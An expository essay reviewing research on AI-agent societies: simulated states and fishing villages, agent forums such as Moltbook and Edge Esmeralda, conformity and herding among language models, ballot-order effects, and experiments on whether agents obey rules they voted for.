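In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a world with no laws, assembly or vote. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by handing authority to a sovereign. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents would do the same.

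Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, rob, trade or donate. When one agent robs another, the victim must fight back or concede, and conceding makes the robber its permanent superior.

In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. In the run that the researchers chart day by day, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, behaviour changed sharply once there was a ruler:

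| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The rules make this ending very likely. When an agent concedes, it and all its subordinates come under the new superior, and nobody can leave. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise, and eight concessions between independent agents reduce it from nine to one. The agents' choices affect how long this takes and which agent ends up in charge.

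Luck also plays a large part in who rules. An agent's chance of winning a fight is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its strength minus its opponent's. The researchers drew strengths from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The strongest of nine agents is typically about 0.6 stronger than the weakest, which gives it only a 64% chance of beating the weakest in a fight.

The prompts encouraged the initial war. They describe the agents as self-centred and free of ethical restraints, and state that robbery can raise an agent's social position while farming can't. Most agents had little need to rob for food at first, because an average day of farming on ten units of land yields 5 units of food, enough for five days.

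In the prompt, the researchers also advise a robbed agent to resist if it has never lost to this robber, and present conceding as the right choice only after many defeats. Agents with longer memories came under one ruler sooner, which the researchers interpret as learning from conflict. The advice in the prompt would also produce this result, because an agent has to remember its defeats to count them.

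The designers also built in much of the later peace. Subordinates must accept whatever the ruler takes, and their prompt forbids them to act against the ruler. In return, the ruler is supposed to protect them by punishing outsiders who rob them and members who cheat on trades, but the list of actions doesn't include punishment. The simulator also completes every trade that both sides accept, and no outsiders remain once everyone has conceded. Agents offered more trades under a ruler but accepted about 30% of them, compared with 33% before, so there is little sign that they trusted one another more.

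Dai and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the model's most likely answer would be the most rational one. When they restricted the agents to likelier answers, the agents took longer to submit or never did, and at one setting they only robbed and resisted. This result fits Hobbes badly, because he expected reason to lead people out of the war, and these agents needed some randomness to get out of it.

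Hobbes also distinguished states that people establish by agreement from states that a conqueror acquires by force. These agents had no way to agree as a group, so they could form a state only by conquest.

### A fishing norm with and without a vote

Gupta and colleagues supplied a vote in their fishing villages and then removed it from some, so the vote's effect can be estimated. Ten villagers share a lake, and each chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the amount of fish in the lake. The prompts don't include this formula, so agents have to learn from results.

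The lake's growth depends on its stock:

growth = *r* × stock × (1 − stock / capacity)

The lake gains the most fish per round when it is half full. With a capacity of 300, that maximum is 45 fish in the rich version (*r* = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh one (*r* = 0.2).

Every round, each agent updates its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community in ordinary language. The agents then vote, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt. Agents can also see how others fish and what they earn, which the researchers call *social learning*. They can fine a villager, but no code checks for violations, so the agents decide who has broken the policy.

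The researchers removed the vote, social learning or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. A run ended when the fish ran out, when a villager starved or after 50 rounds. They report average survival for three of the four combinations and for all the runs together, which implies about 23 rounds for the complete system:

| | No vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| No social learning | 16.2 rounds | 27.1 rounds |
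| Social learning | 17.6 rounds | About 23 rounds |

Villages with only the vote lasted longest, and social learning on its own made almost no difference, so the part that helped most came from the designers. The vote also put one shared policy into every prompt, which may have helped more than the voting itself. The researchers could have tested this by giving a village a sensible policy instead of a vote, but they didn't.

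The agents wrote the policies themselves and, in the published examples, revised them over time. DeepSeek-R1's villagers began with a policy of full effort and had cut it to 0.6 by round 10. By round 40 they had added contributions to a common pool, and by round 50 they had added penalties and priority support for villagers 0 and 5. Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its effort targets essentially unchanged, but the targets in their examples fall from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.6.

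None of the published prompts mentions 0.6, so the agents seem to have arrived at that figure by watching the lake. The agents could choose an effort level, fine someone, propose and vote, but they had no action for giving fish away. The common pool therefore existed only in the text, like the penalties in *Internal vs. External*.

### The charter of the California village

In June 2026, 239 personal AI agents took part in Edge Esmeralda, a real rather than simulated village that ran for a month in Healdsburg, California. Each agent worked for a human resident, recommending events, answering questions and negotiating introductions with other residents' agents.

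Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own account, reports that agents worked on "a living constitution" in Agent Commons, a forum that a participant named Oshyan had built. By the end, the forum had 469 posts, or about two for every agent in the village.

Huxiu says the agents drafted the charter spontaneously, but the organisers don't make that claim. They don't say who proposed the charter, so it could have been an agent, an agent's owner or Oshyan. They also don't explain who could amend it or how an amendment would pass. They don't quote any of the text or mention any decision that followed from it.

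The organisers had also planned for something similar. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced experiments in governance and an "agent plaza" where agents could form groups and develop conventions. It also promised an anonymised dataset by September 2026. Records of who first suggested the charter, and of what the agents' owners had asked them to do, would settle whether the agents started it.

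Huxiu reports two incidents that would have been good tests of a charter. On 13 June, two apparently different agents replied in the same discussion from one account. Any vote in the forum would have needed a rule about shared accounts. On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions as content to sell. Other agents objected, and the argument went on for several rounds. This is the clearest sign of agents discussing limits on one another's conduct, but Huxiu doesn't connect either incident to an article of the charter or report how the argument ended.

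The village also had a shared-resource dilemma, in which agents working for their own residents used up a common supply of credits. Cosmos Institute presents this as a case where agents that serve individuals well can still harm the group, but doesn't mention any attempt by the agents to ration the credits.

People designed the institution that had recorded consequences. Simocracy, a system led by the technology company Protocol Labs, let residents create 82 personas called Sims with their own values and speaking styles. The Sims evaluated proposals and estimated how much value more funding would add to each. An optimiser used these estimates to allocate $10,000 in ten decisions of $1,000 each. The funded projects included 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a trauma-imaging study. Residents didn't confirm the allocation before it entered the public ledger.

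So the agents' judgments moved money through a procedure that people had supplied, while the constitution they worked on themselves has no known effect.

### Governments on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, prompted bolder claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes "The Claw Republic", a community with a manifesto that an agent running on Claude set up as the "first government & society of molts". Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents in the Wild* that agents on the site "spontaneously develop governance" within three to five days.

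The evidence for this is a keyword search, which found 99,952 mentions of governance in about 483,000 posts and comments, but agents can discuss government without forming one. Other results in the same study suggest that few communities lasted long enough to govern anything, since 47.3% of them died within an hour. Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, and no chain of replies was more than four levels deep, which left little of the back-and-forth needed to negotiate a constitution.

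It is also unclear how much of this activity came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as interacting without human users, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. An owner could use such a file to tell an agent to found a republic, and then leave the agent alone.

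People could also post directly on Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found a flaw that let outsiders pose as any agent, and that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.6 million registered agents, an average of roughly 94 each. If a republic on Moltbook gave every account a vote, a few owners could outvote everyone else.

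In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggests that the agent posted on a schedule, and a ratio above 1 suggests that a person prompted it. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

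Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent is acting autonomously, because technical faults can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an agent on a perfect schedule may still be carrying out its owner's wishes. Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This difference is good evidence that irregular posters had attentive owners, but it doesn't show who wrote their posts.

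It is still unclear whether agents started the Claw Republic themselves. Astral Codex Ten warns that a human may have initiated any particularly interesting post, but also reports that its author's own agent, when asked to take part, wrote comments much like other agents'.

Agents can also get a ready-made government. ClawKit, a directory of add-ons for agents, lists one called MoltGov, with five classes of citizen. Newcomers can vote, Senators can amend the constitution, and a Consul has a veto. Becoming a Senator takes at least 90 days, but Moltbook was 57 days old when the listing was last updated, on 26 March. The listing doesn't show that any agents ever used this system.

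The best evidence of self-made rules on Moltbook comes from community norms rather than a government. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. These norms are closer than a manifesto to Ostrom's idea of a working rule, because the agents monitored one another. However, their only sanction was criticism, which their owners' files may have encouraged.

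### Does a borrowed institution count?

Almost every institution in these cases has a human precedent. MoltGov has senators and consuls, and the agents in *Artificial Leviathan* ended up with roughly the state that Hobbes described in *Leviathan*, a book that was very probably in their model's training data.

One position is that agents do not originate an institution when they recombine ones they know from training. Astral Codex Ten notes that Reddit is a major source of training text, so models should be unusually good at imitating its users on a site built like Reddit. Its author founded an imaginary country too when he first discovered social media. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether Moltbook's religions reflect real coordination or patterns from the training data. If a constitution is just a familiar kind of text, writing one shows only that an agent can produce that kind of text.

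The opposing position is that people inherit their institutions too. A new tennis club copies majority voting and the office of treasurer from existing organizations, which doesn't show that its members can't run a club. By this argument, the test should be whether agents choose an institution when they could do otherwise, adapt it to their circumstances and maintain it when that requires sacrifice.

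Which position is right depends on what an experiment is meant to show. Originality matters a great deal if the aim is to explain why governments arise. Dai and colleagues can't confirm Hobbes's theory with a model that has probably learned it and a simulator that makes submission permanent. If the question is whether agents can govern themselves, a borrowed rule is as good as an invented one, and the second test is better.

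Dai and colleagues' agents chose when to submit to another agent, but they could neither adapt the arrangement nor abandon it. Gupta and colleagues' villagers adapted their policies to the lake, although the researchers don't report how often they fined violators. The 50 Minecraft agents that responded to a food shortage with a ration ledger and permits come closest to choosing an institution for themselves, because they had a goal and a problem but no voting procedure to follow. Their run lasted three hours, too short to show whether they would have kept the ledger going once food was plentiful or a powerful agent wanted more than its ration.

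## How a few agents, or the order of a ballot, can move a vote

A few agents can have outsized influence on a vote, even when all the votes are counted correctly. In *Project Sid*, three influencers shifted a tax law that 25 constituents voted on, but it is unclear how. They may have changed the constituents' minds, got their own figures onto the ballot or started a trend that others copied. The order of the options can also affect the result, even if nobody lobbies.

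### Four routes and how to tell them apart

*Persuasion* changes what voters think of a proposal by giving them reasons or information. *Agenda-setting* changes which proposals they can vote on. *Copying* means following other voters without any new reason to like the proposal. *Ballot layout* is the order, labels and wording of the options. Agents can also try to buy votes, but almost all offers to do so in Emergence World failed.

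Agenda-setting can produce a result that most voters would reject if they had another option. Suppose 25 villagers pay a 20% tax, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its ideal. The middle villager's ideal is 12%, with twelve villagers below that and twelve above. An influencer who wants 5% offers a choice between 5% and the existing 20%. For the middle villager, 5% is 7 points too low and 20% is 8 points too high, so it votes for 5%. The twelve below it do the same, so the cut passes. In a vote between 5% and 12%, the middle villager and the twelve above it would have chosen 12%.

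*Propose or Vote* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes outcomes as depending heavily on which alternatives reach a vote and in what order. Few experiments seem to have tested this with language-model agents, although Rehm's expulsion bills passed far more often when they took effect later.

An experimenter can separate the four routes by changing one thing at a time:

| Route | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
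|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Poll voters privately before and after the discussion | Private opinions change and stay changed |
| Agenda-setting | Add the missing option for the same voters | The winner changes, but private rankings don't |
| Copying | Hide the other votes | The landslide shrinks |
| Ballot layout | Shuffle the options and their labels | The winner changes with the order |

Agreement alone, such as that of the voting blocs in NomicLaw, isn't evidence of influence, especially when all the voters run on one model. If the model answers yes to a prompt 98% of the time, 25 agents will produce a landslide without knowing how the others voted.

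### How copying turns 14 votes into 25

In a hypothetical vote, 14 of the 25 villagers lean towards a new levy and 11 lean against it. They hold a series of straw polls. In each poll after the first, every villager sees three neighbours' ballots from the previous poll, drawn at random with repeats allowed, and votes with the majority of the three. Nobody argues for or against the levy or learns anything about it.

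If a share *f* of the last ballots said yes, a villager sees three yes votes with probability *f*³ and exactly two with probability 3*f*²(1 − *f*). The expected share of yes votes in the next poll is the sum of these:

next share = 3*f*² − 2*f*³

A share of 56% becomes 59%, then 63%, and the lead grows faster from there. The table shows the number of yes votes if every poll goes exactly as expected. In the second row, three of the 11 opponents always vote no.

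| Poll | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies | 14 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Three always vote no | 14 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

When every agent copies the others, a narrow lead becomes a near-unanimous vote in seven polls. If three voters refuse to change their votes, the same starting split ends in a landslide for the other side.

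Luck also matters in a group this small. The early polls would typically differ from the expected figures by two or three votes, and "no" would win in roughly a quarter of villages even without stubborn voters. If each villager copied one random ballot instead of the majority of three, the expected number of "yes" votes would stay at 14, but chance would eventually make the village unanimous, and "no" would win 11 times out of 25.

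### Copying without conversation

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested copying among agents that exchanged no messages and so could not persuade one another. Agents running on 13 models chose four songs from a list of 48 new titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some simulated worlds, they could see how many recommendations each song already had.

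When agents chose songs independently, two random halves of the same population had almost the same favourites. Once agents could see popularity counts, parallel worlds with the same model and songs ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when the list also put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than how popular the songs were when agents chose independently.

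In the original experiment with people, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices did not consistently do so. More capable models copied less, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the list was in order of popularity. The comparison is loose because the people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked.

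Copying also affects votes among models. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), models vote for the best answer to difficult science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when agents could see them. Some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their choice. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) reports that people in online communities with public, sequential votes also tend to defer to earlier voters, so a wide margin overstates how many people examined the question. The communities' choices still seemed sound.

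### Giving in to a unanimous group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, ran a similar test on 11 models, using six scripted peers and multiple-choice reasoning questions. They counted how often a model missed a question it had answered correctly alone. The averages are for five of the larger models.

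| What the peers did | Average | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer | 23.5% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% | 37.9% | 15.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% | 26.6% | 43.2% |

In the last row, the models dropped a correct answer after unreliable peers endorsed it, which shows distrust rather than conformity. If voting agents behave the same way, a faction with a bad record could defeat a good proposal by supporting it.

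How often wrong peers change a model's answer depends heavily on the question. Across 23 open models, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that unanimous wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct multiple-choice answers, but 71.0% when models had to recall a fact without options. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers are better at misleading models than correct peers are at correcting them. Labelling an answer as an authority's view also made models more likely to choose it, whether or not it was correct. In an agent town, a title such as "mayor" might have the same effect.

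The most recent models are still susceptible to group pressure. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill a gap in a sentence 100 times each to find out which words they preferred. The models then chose between two words after reading that other participants had all picked the one the models preferred less.

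With ten other participants, the share choosing that word rose by 49 percentage points on average if the model had often used it unprompted. The share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten.

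Many political choices have several plausible options, such as a tax of 10% or 12%, so conformity could affect them more than it affects answers on a factual test. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could also shift a model's position a long way through a series of small, plausible steps.

### Did the agent change its mind?

An agent that gives in to a group may have been persuaded or may only be repeating the group's answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the model to try to tell which had happened. They asked agents to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", which requires working out the country first. Three scripted peers then gave the capital of a different country. As the agent began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal activity to check whether it still represented the original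 country.

The share of agents that gave in to their peers ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. In three of the models, agents that gave in still showed clear traces of the original country. This suggests that a unanimous vote can hide disagreement, but the traces don't prove that the agents still believed the original answer. The traces also appeared when agents hadn't answered before hearing their peers, so the model may work out the country from the question regardless of what it then says.

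Agents running on the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to their neighbours on 8% of questions when they could see their own earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers hid it. What a designer keeps in an agent's memory may therefore affect its answers as much as what its neighbours say.

### How large a committed minority must be

The village with three-ballot samples has a tipping point. If a share *c* of villagers always votes no and the current share of yes votes is *f*, the expected share of yes votes in the next poll is (1 − *c*)(3*f*² − 2*f*³). Once *c* is greater than 1/9, this is lower than *f* for any *f* above zero. Three stubborn villagers out of 25 (12%) would therefore eventually overturn even a majority of 22, while two could do so only by chance.

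Researchers call this tipping point the *critical mass*. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli measured it for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In their naming game, two random agents from a group of 24 each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. They both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five encounters but doesn't mention a wider group.

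The groups nevertheless settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds. Given a choice of Q or M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked the two about equally often, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how the agents responded to experience. An agent chose M 85% of the time after two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, but chose Q only 45% of the time after two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M. Polling the agents privately before the game would not have revealed this bias, which limits how well such polls can predict a group's decision.

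The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and included agents that always played the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest, with the number per 100 ordinary agents in brackets. The "strong" letter is the one groups tend to choose by themselves.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the weak letter | To overturn the strong letter |
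|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2) | 6 (14) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (71) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (26) | 5 (26) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (85) | 16 (200) |

The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak letter without any pressure, but the Llama 2 groups needed a committed majority to give up the strong one. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25% of the whole group, or 33 committed members per 100 ordinary ones.

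Later work confirms that language models have no single critical mass. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that 3% of a large population of DeepSeek agents could replace one convention with another, whereas the reverse change took more than 63%. In small groups, the threshold could also vary substantially from run to run.

The position of committed agents in a network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using the recorded response patterns of four models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest.

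### Three influencers and 25 voters

In *Project Sid*, three of the 28 village agents (10.7%) were influencers and the other 25 were constituents, who voted through GPT-4o. For that model, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of agents needed to overturn a convention was 10% for a weak one and 17% for a strong one, when any agent could meet any other. The influencers' share was just above the threshold for a weak convention, probably by coincidence.

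Agents in the naming game earn points for matching each other, so they score more by adopting a committed minority's letter once they meet its members often enough. A constituent, by contrast, gained nothing by agreeing with an influencer about tax. The letters in the naming game are also equally good, whereas a tax cut leaves an agent with more items.

Committed agents play the naming game, and each meeting with one adds to another agent's memory. The influencers had no vote and little time to talk, but their feedback could shape the ballot directly, which can't happen in the naming game. They also needed less support, because a proposal can bind everyone once enough constituents vote for it, whereas a naming convention changes only when the agents switch.

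### Option order, voting method and persona

The layout of a ballot can change how language models vote, even without influence from other agents. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which 180 students had chosen among 24 city projects for Zurich, replacing the students with agents that ran on GPT-4 or Llama 2. When the researchers reversed the list, the collective ranking of the Llama 2 agents changed substantially. The GPT-4 agents' ranking changed less, but some of their least popular projects rose when the researchers reversed only the ID numbers and left the projects in place. Neither model simply favoured the projects at the top of the list.

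The voting method also affected how the projects ranked. The researchers compared the rankings from four methods, such as approving any number of projects or distributing ten points, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2.

Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects. Personas based on the students' survey answers raised the similarity between GPT-4's collective ranking and the students' from 0.39 to 0.54. However, agents with personas voted for projects in their own district and of their favourite type more than the students did. Whoever writes the personas can therefore influence the result.

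These models are now old, and later findings on order are mixed. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favour early options as a list gets longer, even with the numbering reversed. *CCD-Bench* (2025) calls position effects negligible across 17 models choosing among ten responses to a dilemma. But when models chose one type of response, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance, and an advantage of that size could decide a close vote.

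The wording of a proposal can affect how agents vote on it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English leaned towards "no" whether they were asked if they agreed or disagreed with a statement. If agents had the same bias when voting, a proposal to keep a tax and a proposal to abolish it might both fail.

In real online organisations whose members vote with tokens, the first option on the ballot receives 70% of the voting power, according to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026). But many of these ballots ask members to approve or reject a proposal, so part of the first option's advantage may come from support for the proposal rather than from ballot order.

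### Voters who are too alike

The students in Yang and colleagues' study approved anywhere from 2 to all 24 projects, while GPT-4 agents mostly approved about five. When required to choose exactly five, two GPT-4 agents typically picked three or four of the same projects at the standard randomness setting. Raising that setting made the agents' ballots as varied as the students', but less like the students' actual choices.

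*CrowdLLM* (2025) tackles the same problem by giving each simulated voter randomly generated beliefs. This spread the votes more widely, but several projects still received very few votes until the researchers added a second source of variation.

A group's vote is easier to change when its voters are similar. Among varied voters, reordering the options might affect only the few who were undecided. Twenty-five agents running on one model may all be close to switching their votes, so a change that sways one could sway most of the others too.

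Shuffling the options separately for each voter, as Ashery and colleagues did with their letters, removes the advantage of first place on average, but with two options and 25 voters, chance will sometimes put the same option first on 16 ballots. Because a change of order alone can reverse a group's decision, *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) examines whether a voting rule can give the same result under every order.

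## Do agents obey the rules they adopted?

A proposal can win a vote through good arguments, lobbying or its place on the ballot, but agents may still ignore it once it becomes a rule. Most agents in the imaginary village paid the levy, but it was unclear whether the vote influenced them. People seem to respond better to some rules when they have chosen them, and an experiment published in 2010 measured the difference. Nobody appears to have repeated it with language-model agents.

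### What a test of compliance needs

An experiment on whether agents obey a rule because they adopted it needs four things:

- Agents can break the rule. A levy that code deducts from every purse fails this condition.
- Breaking the rule pays, judged by the goals in the agents' prompts. An agent with no use for coins gives up nothing by paying.
- The experimenter records what agents do, and not only what they say they are willing to do.
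- Some agents live under the same rule without having adopted it.

The last condition is hard to meet because villages that pass a rule may already differ from those that reject it. Suppose six of ten villages vote for the levy, and the experimenter imposes it on the other four. If those four pay less, the vote itself may not be the reason, since the six villages probably had more agents who were willing to pay in the first place. Economists call this problem *selection*. To avoid it, the experimenter has to compare agents who voted the same way and live under the same rule, but who differ in whether their votes counted.

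### The human benchmark

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, made this comparison with 276 students at Brown University. In groups of four, the students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each time with a random partner from their group. Each player either cooperated or defected and earned these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
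| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without a fine, a player always earns more by defecting. The groups then voted on a 12-point fine for defecting against a cooperator. A computer randomly chose whether to count each group's votes and, if not, whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had determined this, and then played ten more rounds.

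The fine was too small to make cooperation safe. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, a player can expect 40*p* + 10 points from cooperating and 8*p* + 40 from defecting. Cooperation therefore pays only when *p* is above 30/32, or about 94%. Actual cooperation was well below that in the first round after the vote:

| | Fine chosen by vote | Fine imposed by computer |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for it | 82% of 55 | 58% of 33 |
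| Players who had voted against it | 41% of 17 | 42% of 31 |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Unlike the first row, the bottom row is affected by selection, because supporters made up 76% of the players under a voted fine but only 52% under an imposed one. Among players who wanted the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when it was voted in than when it was imposed. Among those who had opposed it, the source of the fine made no difference in that round, but only 17 of them played under the voted fine.

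Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that a fine adopted by vote raised cooperation by about 55 points. They attribute roughly 36 points to the fine itself, 14 to the players having chosen it and 4 to selection. Supporters' extra cooperation under a voted fine lasted for the rest of the game, at 20 to 32 points a round.

Players also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want to cooperate, but the researchers conclude that this information doesn't explain the effect. A follow-up paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in a task where one person's pay doesn't depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may therefore matter mainly when people have to rely on one another. The Minecraft villagers didn't have to, because their taxes paid for nothing, so even humans in their place might have paid the same amount whoever set the rate.

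The students' fine was also an executable rule, and the instructions called the two actions "1" and "2" without mentioning a fine. The experiment measured how well a policy worked when people had chosen it, which is slightly different from measuring whether they obeyed a command. A stricter test for agents would present the rule only as text.

### Joining a group that can punish

The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* each choose an institution instead of voting on one. Seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Only members of the sanctioning group can reward or punish one another after contributing. The simulator multiplies each group's pot by 1.6 and divides it among that group's members. A token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, while a token spent on punishment takes away 3.

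If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 − (20 × 1.6 / 7), or about 15.4 tokens. Cancelling this gain takes six punishment tokens, one from each of the other members. The researchers count an agent as a free rider in any round when it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Sanctioning group chosen | Free riding |
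|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The first four are conventional models, and the others are reasoning models. The conventional models contributed 15.4 tokens on average and the reasoning models 9.5. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3.

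Reasoning models often took a free ride, but not all of them did. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, although it stuck to a fixed contribution that was well below the maximum. In one round, o1-mini explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", a goal that the researchers had deliberately left out of its prompt. The researchers ran these experiments in early 2025, and later evidence on reasoning is mixed. For example, extended reasoning improved the results of five of the eight models facing a scarce lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

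The study measures cooperation well, but it doesn't measure obedience, because neither group has a rule about how much to contribute. It also can't separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of letting agents choose their group. Llama agents almost always chose the sanctioning group and contributed nearly everything, but they might have contributed as much without sanctions. Testing this would require assigning some agents to a group at random.

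The GPT-4o-mini agents joined the group without sanctions about 41% of the time, yet they never free-rode in either group, so something other than the threat of punishment seems to have kept them contributing. Every model also used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

### A vote on a dam

*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, introduces De CivAI, a simulated society facing a problem much like the imaginary village's. A flood is coming, and the agents need to build a dam together. They have personalities, emotions and memories, and they discuss the problem, propose policies and vote. *AgentCity* describes De CivAI as a legislature without blockchain enforcement, meaning no automatic contracts carry out its decisions.

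According to the paper's abstract, democratic policy-making can "significantly influence" the agents' willingness to cooperate, but the abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the change. It also doesn't mention a society that received the same dam policy without a vote.

An agent can be willing to build a dam but not turn up to work on it. The discussion could also have changed the agents' attitudes before anyone voted. Testing a society that discussed the flood and then had a policy imposed on it would help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting.

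### How the earlier experiments compare

The table shows whether each earlier experiment measured compliance with rules that agents had voted for or that their elected leaders had set.

| Experiment | Compliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | Measured | Agents could keep their items, and the researchers recorded deposits |
| Karten and colleagues | Forced by code | The simulator collects the elected planner's taxes |
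| Law in Silico | Measured in part, for imposed laws | The company could break the law, but nobody voted on it |
| Srinivasan and Patapati | Not measured | The main index covers what agents say and write |
| NomicLaw | Not measured | The winning laws never apply to anything |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Measured in part | Agents could exceed the elected leader's quota, and the simulator recorded catches |
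| Niranjani and colleagues | Measured in part | Average contributions don't show whether each agent met its group's minimum |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Forced by code | Laws run in the simulator |
| Emergence World | Not measured | The crime count covers punches, theft and arson, not breaches of the new articles |

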